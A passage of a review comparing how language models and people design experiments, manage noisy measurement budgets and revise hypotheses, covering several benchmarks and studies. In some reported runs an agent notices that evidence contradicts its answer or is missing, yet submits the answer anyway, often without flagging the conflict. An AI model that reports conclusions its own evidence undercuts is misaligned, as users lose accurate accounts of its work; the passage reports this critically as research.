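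The purpose-trained program's advantage suggests that models still don't use some of the available information. Edwards and colleagues describe one screen in which this program found 24 hits in its first 300 genes. It then found 11 more in its next 100 when it had the labels and seven when it didn't. Their best system used a language model for the first three rounds, when prior knowledge is most useful, and then switched to the trained program. It found 27.7% of the hits after testing about 5% of the genes.

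### Sixty noisy measurements

In the gene studies, which used completed screens, a model couldn't spend part of its budget on measuring a gene again. Karim and Keon (2026) built a simulation called Wellocate to study the choice of whether to repeat a measurement, described in *Explore or Confirm?*, an October preprint from the company Xstendyl. Their study had no human participants, and they leave one with human experimenters to future work.

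Each candidate in Wellocate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, so there are 160,000 candidates. Each has a hidden true value, and the highest is 8.76. The agent starts with a candidate of known value and has 15 rounds of four measurements, 60 in all. It can measure new candidates or repeat old ones. At the end it names one candidate, which the simulation scores on its true value.

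Only 7% of candidates work, and the simulation rejects orders for the rest. The agent can name a replacement after a rejection, but it loses the measurement if three replacements are rejected. About 15% of valid orders fail at random. The remaining valid orders return the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 7.3%, an estimate based on a real protein experiment.

The main set of true values, called the grid, came from a random generator. Two others came from real experiments on the proteins GB1 and PhoQ, with the letters scrambled. The scrambling was necessary because when Karim and Keon left GB1's real letters in place, Claude Opus 4.7 named the best measured variant in the first round of 11 out of 20 campaigns, evidently from memory.

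Five models played without tools and with the full history in each prompt. Three had reasoning switched off, and the other two used their lowest setting. The prompt didn't mention that readings contain error. For comparison, Karim and Keon wrote three scripted strategies:

- The guessing rule repeats its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and otherwise tries variants that differ from it by one letter.
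- The informed rule does the same but knows in advance which candidates work.
- The model-guided rule estimates from its own readings how much each letter contributes, orders the candidates it predicts will be best, and spends the last three rounds repeating its four leaders.

To see where an agent went wrong, Karim and Keon split the shortfall of its final choice into two parts:

shortfall = (best possible − best measured) + (best measured − final choice)

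The first bracket is the exploration loss, which is large when the agent never measured a good candidate. The second is the selection loss, which is large when the agent measured a good candidate but chose a worse one. On average, the best candidate that Gemini 3.1 Pro measured on the grid fell 0.70 short of the best possible, and its final choice was 0.38 worse than that candidate.

| Player | Share of measurements that were repeats (grid) | Exploration loss (grid) | Selection loss (grid) | Final choice (grid) | Final choice (GB1) |
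|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 | 6.09 |

On the grid, the informed rule reached 8.00 and the model-guided rule 7.93, so all three scripts beat all five models. Karim and Keon say the first three models in the table over-confirm, because they repeat measurements far more often than the scripts, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro under-confirms. In 78% of its campaigns on the grid, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a candidate it had measured only once, compared with 2% for the guessing rule.

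The five models' final choices on the grid were similar in quality, although the models chose their measurements very differently. DeepSeek V3.1 made the best final choice of the five, even though 91% of its measurements were repeats. Measured from the starting candidate's value of 6.87, the models achieved between 40% and 47% of the possible improvement, and the guessing rule achieved 53%. On the grid, a model's share of repeats is a poor predictor of how good its final choice will be.

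The scripts also had an advantage because Karim and Keon set the number of repeats for the guessing and informed rules after the runs, using whichever number worked best on each landscape. The models did somewhat worse than a well-tuned simple strategy, but on the grid they scored about the same as a guessing rule that never repeats a measurement (7.71).

The results on GB1 are harder to dismiss because the best candidates there are much further apart relative to the noise. A single measurement usually ranks them correctly, and the best scripts rarely repeat one. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates, respectively, in 60 measurements, and their final choices were very poor. GPT-6.1 Sol appeared to beat the guessing rule on GB1, but this result is uncertain because the model chose the same candidate in 12 of its 30 campaigns.

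PhoQ was hard for every model and script. None averaged more than 2.63, and three of the models scored about the same as the guessing rule.

A high share of repeats isn't always a mistake in a real laboratory. A lab that measures every candidate three times spends 67% of its budget on repeats. In Wellocate, measuring a new candidate uses as much of the budget as repeating a measurement, but a real lab has to make a new variant before it can measure it. Repeats can also reveal instrument drift, which the simulation doesn't include. Karim and Keon acknowledge that an agent that repeats too many measurements in Wellocate might be repeating a reasonable number for a real lab.

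Some of the repeats were wasteful, though. The counts include repeats of the starting candidate, whose value was already in the prompt. In a larger study of prompts on the grid, excluding these reduces Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of repeats from 94% to 70%. In a separate one-round test, the models were told that readings were exact, so repeating a measurement could not add information. Claude Opus 4.7 still used 24% of its measurements on repeats, Gemini 2.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek V3.1 56%. These shares rose to between 62% and 95% when the models were told that readings were noisy, so they do respond to noise, but it can't be their only reason for repeating measurements.

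### What the three aids changed

Karim and Keon tested three explanations for the repeats, each with an aid that should reduce them if the explanation is right. If models lose track of their readings, a ledger with the number, average and uncertainty of the readings for each candidate should help. If they don't know where to look, a note on how the letters determine a candidate's value should help. And if they run out of ideas, a menu of ten untried candidates should help. The changes in the share of repeats on the grid, in percentage points, were:

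| Aid | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | +4.4 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Note on the landscape | −4.7 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Menu | −18.2 | −26.2 | −31.4 |

Only the menu made much difference, and Karim and Keon conclude that these models repeat measurements because they run short of new candidates worth trying. The main reason can't be that the models avoid new names because the simulation rejects most of them. In a further experiment, rejections carried no penalty, and at least 75% of the models' measurements were still repeats.

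The menu also did part of the search, because it listed neighbours of the agent's three best candidates and ranked them with a statistical model fitted to the agent's readings. The experiment therefore can't show whether an unranked list would have worked as well.

Fewer repeats also did little to improve the final choices on the grid. With the menu, the best candidate that Gemini 2.5 Flash measured improved by 0.17, but its selection loss grew by 0.13. For DeepSeek V3.1, the changes were 0.08 and 0.10, which roughly cancelled out. On GB1, where choosing among measured candidates is easy, both models' final choices improved by more than three units.

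Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns on the grid, replacing the last round with repeats of its leading candidates. Repeating the top three recovered about 23% of its selection loss, and using the last two rounds for repeats recovered about 27%. By the end, the model had dozens of candidates with a single reading each, far too many to check in four or eight measurements. Karim and Keon suggest spreading the repeats over the whole campaign, which seems sensible, but they did not test this on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

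At a medium reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated fewer measurements and tried more candidates, but their final choices got worse by 0.10 to 0.26. Most of the new candidates were not good. A small program that Karim and Keon trained by trial and reward on similar landscapes chose better than all five models on the grid, and it almost never repeated a measurement. Most of these models seem to have more trouble finding good candidates than checking them.

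### Choosing experiments that separate explanations

Wellocate rewards finding the best candidate, but scientists often want to know which explanation is correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) tested this with simulated chemical reactions in which a catalyst helps turn a starting material, the substrate, into a product. Each reaction follows one of 20 known mechanisms. In each of five rounds, the agent chooses the starting amounts of substrate, catalyst and product. The simulation returns noisy measurements, and a program reports how well each mechanism fits all the data so far.

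In one example, the remaining candidates included one mechanism in which the catalyst must bind a second substrate molecule and two in which the catalyst must first become active. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed starting with very little substrate and an equal amount of catalyst. The first binding step would then use up most of the substrate, so the reaction should stall if it needs a second molecule but continue if it needs only an active catalyst. Mistral Large 3 had almost the same candidates and proposed adding some product, which had little to do with the differences it had identified.

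A run counted as correct if the true mechanism fitted the data best after five rounds. The program did the fitting, so the score mainly depends on how informative the chosen experiments were. Ten models attempted 200 reactions each:

| Method | Correct mechanism |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% |
| Evenly spread experiments, fixed in advance | 46.5% |
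| Bayesian optimization | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the evenly spread experiments is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. Kuroki and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.7 also beat both standard methods, but its lead over the evenly spread experiments is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Bayesian optimization, which uses past results to choose the next experiment, did worse than a plan that ignored the results. It was a fairly weak baseline, though, because it had only five rounds and no description of the mechanisms. A tool that computes approximate expected information gain provides a more informative comparison. After each round, it simulates 100 possible experiments under every mechanism and chooses the experiment expected to leave the least uncertainty. It was more accurate than every other method, including Gemini 3.1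 Pro. A lab with a good simulator and a full list of explanations would therefore do better to use the tool, but labs often have neither.

It is less clear how Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its experiments. When Kuroki and colleagues withheld the descriptions of the mechanisms and left only the labels M1 to M20 with their fit scores, its accuracy hardly changed, at 60.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 44.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have switched to a different strategy that worked equally well, or it may never have relied much on the descriptions.

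Kuroki and colleagues also had two language models grade the agents' written reasoning. Nearly all the agents could say which mechanisms the results favoured. They differed more in whether the proposed experiment tested the difference they had described, and in whether they predicted what each mechanism would produce. The more accurate models got higher grades on both. But when a new prompt told nine of the models to make explicit predictions, all nine got higher prediction grades and none became measurably more accurate.

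Two researchers with chemistry expertise checked a sample of these grades. They did not choose experiments themselves, so the benchmark has no human score.

### Comparisons that include people

Few studies of experimental budgets have had people do the same task. The best is the Battleship study by Grand and colleagues, which also offers a simple rule for deciding at each turn whether to ask a question or take a shot. The player should ask if

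0.95 × (expected chance of a hit after the answer) > (chance of a hit now)

where both chances refer to the best available shot. Suppose the best shot has a 30% chance of a hit. A question has two equally likely answers, after which the best shot would have a 50% or a 30% chance, or 40% on average. Multiplying by 0.95 gives 38%, so the question is worthwhile. If the answers would leave chances of 34% and 28%, the result is 29.5%, and the player should shoot. The factor of 0.95 expresses a slight preference for acting now.

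People and GPT-5 both asked several questions early and saved some for later, although individual people varied a lot. Llama-4-Scout tended to ask all 15 of its questions at the start, before it could use the results of any shots to decide what to ask. With the rule above, and with questions and shots chosen by calculation, it spread its questions out and beat people on the same board in 82% of games, up from 8%.

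Saving questions is useful because a later question can build on what the shots have revealed. But people left almost half of their questions unused, even though asking one did not use up a shot. Asking more would probably have helped them, though it would have taken more time and effort. GPT-5 asked no more than people did, so fatigue can't be the only reason to stop asking.

Battleship can't show how people divide a budget between testing new candidates and repeating earlier tests, because a shot always reveals what is on the square and players have no reason to fire at it again. Wellocate measures this choice, but human data on it are still missing.

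Comparisons with laboratory scientists are even rarer. *Agentic supervision of iterative assay design in high-throughput regulatory genomics* comes closest. An agent designed sets of DNA sequences for an experiment on how DNA controls gene activity, and its sets did better than those from a group of strategies that people had designed. But a program predicted the results in place of laboratory measurements, and a strategy written in advance can't respond to surprising results the way its author could.

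Giving scientists the Wellocate task would be fairly easy, because the software is public and a campaign takes only 15 rounds of four orders. The study would measure how they manage a limited budget when results are noisy. But it would underestimate how well they choose experiments in their own field, because the scrambled letters would prevent them from using what they know about proteins.

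## Revising a hypothesis after a surprising result

When a result contradicts their hypothesis, scientists can doubt the result, change the hypothesis, or find a way to accept both. A player in Wellocate can similarly measure a promising candidate again or give up on it after a poor reading. Language models face this choice too, and they sometimes notice a contradiction but carry on as before.

### How people respond to anomalies

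An anomaly is a result that conflicts with someone's theory. In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (1993), Clark Chinn and William Brewer listed seven ways people respond to one. In the examples below, someone believes that a single blicket is always enough to switch on a causal machine, then sees two objects fail separately but work together.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignore the result | Carry on as if nothing had happened |
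| Reject it | "The machine misfired" |
| Exclude it from the theory | "My rule isn't about this kind of machine" |
| Set it aside | "I'll work that out later" |
| Reinterpret it | "The objects weren't touching the machine properly before" |
| Adjust the theory slightly | "One blicket is enough, but a weak one needs help" |
| Change the theory | "This machine needs both" |

Most of these responses leave the theory intact, but they aren't all mistakes. Equipment does malfunction, and it can be sensible to set an odd result aside until there is more evidence.

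In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on molecular biology lab meetings and found that unexpected results were common. The scientists usually first suspected a problem with their method. They tended to look for a new explanation once similar surprises kept occurring.

### When it is reasonable to doubt the result

In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026), Qin, Gao and colleagues express this kind of doubt as a single number, the share of tests that work when the hypothesis is right. Suppose a researcher gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.8, and it predicts that a test will succeed. If the hypothesis is wrong, the test always fails. If it is right, the test works 70% of the time and fails 30% of the time for some other reason, such as a stiff lock or a bad reagent. After one failure, Bayes' rule gives

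P(hypothesis | failure) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.55

With perfect tests, the 0.3 becomes 0 and a single failure reduces the probability to 0. The table shows how the probability changes if the researcher repeats the test and it keeps failing.

| Tests that work when the hypothesis is right | After one failure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
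| 70% | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If tests work 70% of the time, a researcher should still lean slightly towards the hypothesis after one failure but not after two. This fits what Dunbar saw in laboratories, where people checked the method after one surprise and reconsidered the theory after repeated surprises.

The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If the reagent is bad, the test will fail every time, and repeating it with the same bottle adds no evidence. The researcher also needs to estimate the test's reliability separately, such as by trying it on a sample with a known answer. Otherwise, someone could keep any hypothesis forever by trusting the test less after every failure. A test that never works fails whether or not the hypothesis is right, so its failures are not evidence either way.

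### A false rule and unreliable keys

Qin and colleagues used this idea to analyse an experiment by Mia Radovanovic, Ece Yucer and Jessica Sommerville. One hundred children aged seven to ten had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. In a video, a teacher had told them that each key opened the box of the same colour, but this worked only for the red box. The number on the key actually had to match the number of shapes on the box. Even the right key sometimes failed, and children often retried a failed key straight away.

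Of the 100 children, 66% opened all five boxes. When they later chose a key for each of several new boxes shown in pictures, only 15% applied the number rule. Most of the others followed some other rule, and 26 children showed no clear preference. Children could open a box by trying one key after another, so they didn't need an explanation to succeed.

Thirty of the children also never picked up a box, which was the only way to see the full number of shapes, so they lacked the evidence they needed to find the number rule. Their failure to find it therefore reflects poor exploration at least as much as reluctance to give up the teacher's rule.

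Qin and colleagues fitted a model to each child. In the model, a hypothesis is a list of which keys should open which boxes. They compared the full model with versions that treated every result as reliable, versions that could not generate new lists, and a version with both limits. The full model fitted the children best and ended up with the number rule in about 20% of simulations, close to the children's 15%.

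Removing the ability to invent lists worsened the model's fit much more than removing the doubt about results (standardised differences of 1.34 and 0.39). This is partly because the team included the number rule in the fixed set of hypotheses. A version limited to that set always ended up with the number rule, but most children did not. The smaller difference is better evidence that children allow for unreliable keys, since both versions in that comparison could invent lists.

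The team also had language models write the hypotheses as short programs. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 could find the number rule, while DeepSeek V3.2 never did, even with reliable keys and a full description of the boxes. Models that opened every box without finding the rule had usually combined several unrelated explanations, much as the children may have done.

The prompt gave the language models the colour rule as a starting hypothesis, and all of them tested it first, while 21 of the 100 children began with a key of another colour. Because of that prompt, the difference is only weak evidence about whether models trust teachers more than children do. Qin and colleagues don't offer these programs as a theory of how children think, and they leave a matched comparison with adults to future work.

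### A small pool of hypotheses

People can't compare every possible rule with every result, so a realistic account of revision has to explain how they manage by considering only a few rules. In *Doing experiments and revising rules with natural language and probabilistic reasoning* (2024), Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld, Le and Ellis proposed an account in which a language model generates possible rules and a separate calculation evaluates them. They compared this method with people in a game like Zendo, in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes and learn whether each one fits a hidden rule. To match the human data, they had to assume that people also consider rules that hold only most of the time.

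Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, extended the method to more tasks. Each hypothesis is a sentence in English with a short program that checks it. After every result, the method does three things:

1. GPT-4 reads the results and the current pool of hypotheses and writes some revised ones.
2. The calculation gives each hypothesis a weight, which is higher for short sentences and for rules that fit the results.
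3. The method drops unlikely hypotheses and copies likely ones, so the pool stays small.

In the Zendo task, the starting weight of a hypothesis is inversely proportional to the square of its word count. "Contains a red block" has four words and "contains a red block touching a blue block" has eight, so the shorter rule starts with four times the weight. Suppose the player builds an arrangement in which a red block stands apart from a blue one, and is told that it doesn't fit the hidden rule. The shorter rule predicted that it would fit, and the longer rule predicted that it wouldn't. On average in the model, a prediction that an arrangement will fit is wrong 30% of the time, and a prediction that it won't fit is right 90% of the time. The odds in favour of the shorter rule therefore fall from 4:1 to 4:3. A second such result lowers them to 4:9, so the longer rule becomes the more probable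 one after two anomalies, as in the example with unreliable tests.

Each human player ran seven tests and then judged eight new arrangements. Players were better at recognising arrangements that broke the rule than ones that followed it. The model reproduced this pattern, but GPT-4 alone did not. The model also predicted people's answers better than a statistical learner designed for this dataset.

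It matched people best when its computing budget was limited. With a larger budget the match eventually got worse, which suggests that people consider few hypotheses. A number task supports this. People saw examples of a hidden category one at a time, in one of two orders:

- 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39
- 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39

When 31 came early, people tended to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that hypothesis, although most of the later numbers were multiples of three. When 31 came late, they tended to keep "multiples of three" and disregard the 31. An exact Bayesian calculation would reach the same conclusion in both cases, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. Considering only a small pool of hypotheses can produce this order effect, since an early 31 may eliminate "multiples of three" before the supporting examples arrive. Order had a stronger effect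 on people who had to memorise other numbers at the same time, and the model behaved like them when Piriyakulkij and colleagues cut its pool from 70 hypotheses to 20.

This may explain why people stick with a hypothesis after contrary evidence, since they may no longer have a better alternative in mind. But a good match doesn't prove that people think this way, and other mechanisms could produce order effects. Piriyakulkij and colleagues deliberately left out reasoning models, so their finding that language models alone do not behave like people applies to GPT-4 and similar models.

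Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, reached a more favourable conclusion about language models without the added calculation. In their task, the learner sees sets of objects, such as a medium blue rectangle, guesses which ones are "wudsy", and receives the correct labels after each set. The hidden rule might be "blue or small, but not both". Across four experiments, language models predicted human behaviour at least as well as Bayesian models with built-in logical operators, which had been the best account of this task. The language models also differed from the Bayesian models in their predictions about which rules people infer, so they are probably not just reproducing the Bayesian calculation.

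The two results are compatible because the tasks and methods differ. Loo and colleagues gave the learner its examples, while Zendo players had to choose their own tests. Loo and colleagues also adjusted some models' internal weights, so not all of their results describe models as released.

### Stating probabilities before and after the evidence

Researchers can also ask people and models for probabilities and check whether these change as Bayes' rule requires. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) compared 294 people from an earlier study with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave 420 responses each. In the task, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The participant estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, then learns that one of the two recently performed surgery and estimates it again.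 The participant also states what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, so the researchers can calculate what the second estimate should have been.

Both models came about as close to their calculated answers as people did. But in 99% to 100% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero, which means the surgeon must be the doctor, whatever the first estimate was. For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that the woman is the doctor and that 30% of doctors perform surgery, then learns that she performed surgery. The chance that she is the doctor rises to 91% if 1% of nurses also perform surgery, and to 100% if none do. The task therefore tested whether people could combine an expectation with uncertain evidence, but it barely tested this in the models.

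The order of the questions also mattered. When Claude began by stating how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, all 210 of its final estimates were 100%, but when it answered that question last, the median was 95%. Order had smaller effects on GPT-4o and people. Vitali and Banaji also found that models, like people, judged someone harshly for drawing the same kind of inference they had drawn themselves. This result concerns social judgement, but it also suggests that a model can apply a rule in one setting and reject it in another.

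### Evidence in 25,000 agent runs

Scientific agents face a harder problem because nobody points out the relevant result or asks for a new estimate. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

Four of the domains mainly require the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating a material or operating an atomic force microscope. Three require it to form and test hypotheses: working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identifying ions in a solution, and inferring a hidden electrical circuit. Planning how to synthesise a molecule falls in between. The best agents scored nearly perfectly on the procedural tasks with the most guidance, but none reached 60% on the broadest versions of the ion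 and spectrum tasks.

Each model ran in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and actions in a single text, and in the other, it calls tools in a structured format. Each model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success. The task and its breadth accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that improving scaffolds alone can't fix the agents' reasoning. The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because both scaffolds were simple loops and the study didn't test any with planning or better memory. The three models also differed a lot in strength, which makes the choice of model look more important. Scaffolds can matter a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

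To study the reasoning itself, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 626 ReAct traces. It marked steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments, and then drew links between them, for instance from a result to the hypothesis it contradicted. Across these traces, 68% contained evidence that the agent never used, 71% contained no revision of a hypothesis, and 26% contained a revision after a refutation. In only 7% did the agent bring several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis. The models differed considerably:

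| Found in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No hypothesis revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Hypothesis revised after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

(In the text of an appendix, the team gives 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o for revision after a refutation. The figures in the table fit the overall 26% much better.)

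In one run, Claude left a contradiction unresolved. It suspected that a molecule was a certain isopropyl ester and simulated that ester's spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. Claude wrote that the molecule therefore wasn't the isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer. Simulations do contain errors, so blaming the simulation is one of Chinn and Brewer's ordinary responses, but Claude had no particular reason to think that this one had miscounted the hydrogens.

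### What the trace labels can show

The 68% figure sounds worse than it is, because a trace counts if even one result goes unused, and the labelling treats every tool output as evidence, including lists of files. If an agent sees 20 results and has a 5% chance of not using each one, 64% of its traces will contain at least one unused result. Claude had the highest rate of the three models, but it was also the strongest and tended to make the most tool calls, so it had more opportunities to leave a result unused.

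The 71% figure isn't a failure rate either, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, and an agent following a known procedure may not need a hypothesis at all. A more informative measure would be how often an agent revised its hypothesis when a result contradicted it. The table gives only a rough idea of this, because one trace can contain both a revision and an unresolved contradiction. Still, more of Claude's traces contained a revision after a refutation (41%) than an unresolved contradiction (23%), while GPT-4o's two figures were about equal.

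Ríos-García and colleagues had three experts check the labels in 25 traces. The experts agreed with Claude's labels 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6% of the time. But this check seems to have tested mainly whether the labels Claude supplied were right. "Never used" and "no revision" depend on the absence of links, and Claude was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of. Claude also read the traces in windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed cases in which an agent used a result much later. Both problems would make the agents look more careless than they were. An agent can also use a result without mentioning it.

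The team also concludes that agents don't adapt their reasoning to the task as a human practitioner would. However, the share of traces with unused evidence varied, from 82% in procedural tasks to 60% in tasks that required hypotheses. More importantly, the team labelled no human traces, so the contrast with human practitioners is an assumption, and the study can't show whether people would do better on these measures. Chemists thinking aloud would probably leave some results unused too, and Chinn and Brewer's list suggests they would explain others away.

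The team's experiment with injected traces doesn't depend on the labels. They started agents partway through an earlier run, with its reasoning and tool calls already in the history. In a procedural task (training a program to predict material properties), one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve the results. In the spectrum and ion tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run. When they received nearly all of a failed run instead, they succeeded at most 12% of the time, compared with at least 40% in the procedural task.

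This is fairly good evidence that agents have trouble abandoning a mistaken line of reasoning. But the ion task limits the amount of sample, and the team's rerunning of earlier tool calls may have left some agents with too little for the tests they needed. The abstract also states that the reasoning problems persist when agents receive nearly complete successful runs. But the experiment measured success, which rose sharply, so it doesn't show whether the agents handled evidence any differently.

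In the spectrum and ion tasks, the chance that an agent succeeded on every attempt fell below 5% within four to six attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time would do about as badly, since its chance of succeeding five times in a row is about 3%. For this experiment, the team had also excluded tasks that agents always solved, choosing only those solved between 20% and 80% of the time. The result is a reason not to rely on one successful run, but it isn't separate evidence of poor reasoning.

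GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.5 were already available when the study appeared. A later study tested several newer models and did not rely on labelled traces.

### Withdrawing or reversing the evidence

Some models in AutumnBench kept to a rule after the test contradicted it, but a trace alone can't show whether an answer depends on the evidence. Zhang and Li tested this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) by changing the data. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells, and made several versions of each data file. One version kept the evidence for the correct answer, another removed it, and a third reversed it so the data supported a different option. They checked each change with a statistic chosen in advance and ran the same agents on every version.

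Zhang and Li count an answer towards what they call evidence-grounded accuracy only if it meets three conditions. It must be correct on the original data. When the evidence disappears, the agent must change its answer or report that the data can't settle the question. When the evidence is reversed, the agent must switch to the option the evidence now supports.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
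|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged only 41%. In one run, Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from a file and asked the agent which gene identified the endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway because it was "the only option left".

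The agent had some reason to give that answer, because it had to choose one of the options and PECAM1 is a marker of endothelial cells. When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents reported in 35% of runs that the data couldn't decide the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. A user who read the report would know not to rely on the data, but a benchmark that scored only the answer would give full marks. When Zhang and Li added an option stating that the data were insufficient, the credit for unsupported answers fell by more than half, and accuracy on the original data did not change. The forced choice therefore explains much of this "noticing without acting", and the runs in which the agent gave no warning are more worrying.

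The reversed data are a better test because they support one of the available answers. Claude agents followed them in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Keeping the original answer can be rational if an agent is very sure of the biology. If it starts with a probability of 0.99 and the test is right 70% of the time, one contrary result lowers the probability only to about 0.98. But an agent that distrusts the data for this reason should mention the conflict, and most of the runs that kept the original answer did not. Agents were only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types (67%).

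Prior knowledge seems to explain much of this. Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. When the Claude agents had no data, their accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, which is close to guessing. When they had the data, their accuracy hardly changed, so they could still do the analysis. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs with the codes, compared with 58% with the real names.

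This may also be why Haiku, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. It could give fewer of the correct answers without the data, so prior knowledge was less likely to override the data. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 18 questions. Some of Haiku's lead also came from cases where it changed its answer after the evidence was removed but didn't report that anything was missing. Under a stricter measure that requires such a report, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

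Zhang and Li's main comparison has no human participants, and a biologist who knows the standard marker genes might also stay with a familiar answer. Prior knowledge usually helps scientists, and in these tasks it gave the models the right answer most of the time. It becomes a problem when an experiment is meant to test whether the accepted answer is wrong.

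## Comparisons with working scientists

Research questions rarely have known answers, so studies that compare models with working scientists need another way to judge performance. Some use expert opinion, and others use a published result or a benchmark score. The scientists' role also varies widely, and in several of these studies they never attempted the models' task.

| What the models did | What the scientists did | Who or what judged the models |
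|---|---|---|
| Proposed hypotheses for recent papers | Rated the hypotheses about their own papers | The same scientists |
| Proposed research ideas | Wrote rival ideas and carried out both kinds | Other scientists, who didn't know the source |
| Predicted experimental results | Predicted results in their own subfield | Published results |
| Judged hypotheses from evidence | Ranked kinds of evidence by relevance | Published data |
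| Answered an open research question | Supplied the question from an unpublished paper | The same scientists |
| Trained other models to behave better | Proposed methods without testing them | Benchmark scores |

### Proposing hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (June 2026). They began with 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. OpenAI's o3-mini summarised the puzzle behind each paper and picked out the authors' hypotheses. Twenty-six models then received the puzzle and its background, without those hypotheses, and proposed their own.

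Each scientist received five of the models' hypotheses and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and appeal as a research project. After removing careless responses, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, or about one scientist for every 18 preprints. The respondents resembled those who didn't reply in age, citations, output and previous use of AI.

Scientists rarely proposed null hypotheses, which are claims that two things are unrelated or that a treatment makes no difference, and every model proposed them even more rarely. According to the abstract, no model spontaneously proposes one, which is a stronger claim than the results support. An agent that doesn't consider the possibility of no effect may use all its experiments to choose between several effects, none of which exists.

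The comparison favours the scientists in one respect, because their hypotheses came from finished papers. An author who has already found no effect may present "no effect" as the hypothesis, whereas the models were given only the puzzle. It would be fairer to use hypotheses that scientists registered before collecting data. Bao and colleagues suspect that journals are partly responsible for the difference, because they publish few null results, so most of what scientists know about failed ideas never reaches the training text. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

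For a given paper, the 19 models without reasoning also proposed hypotheses that were more alike than those of any other group. The team compared hypotheses using a program that turns each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The five reasoning models, all from 2025 or earlier, proposed more varied hypotheses than the models without reasoning. The team could not firmly conclude whether the reasoning models' or the scientists' hypotheses were more varied, so the title's claim that AI lacks the imagination to diverge is based mostly on models without reasoning.

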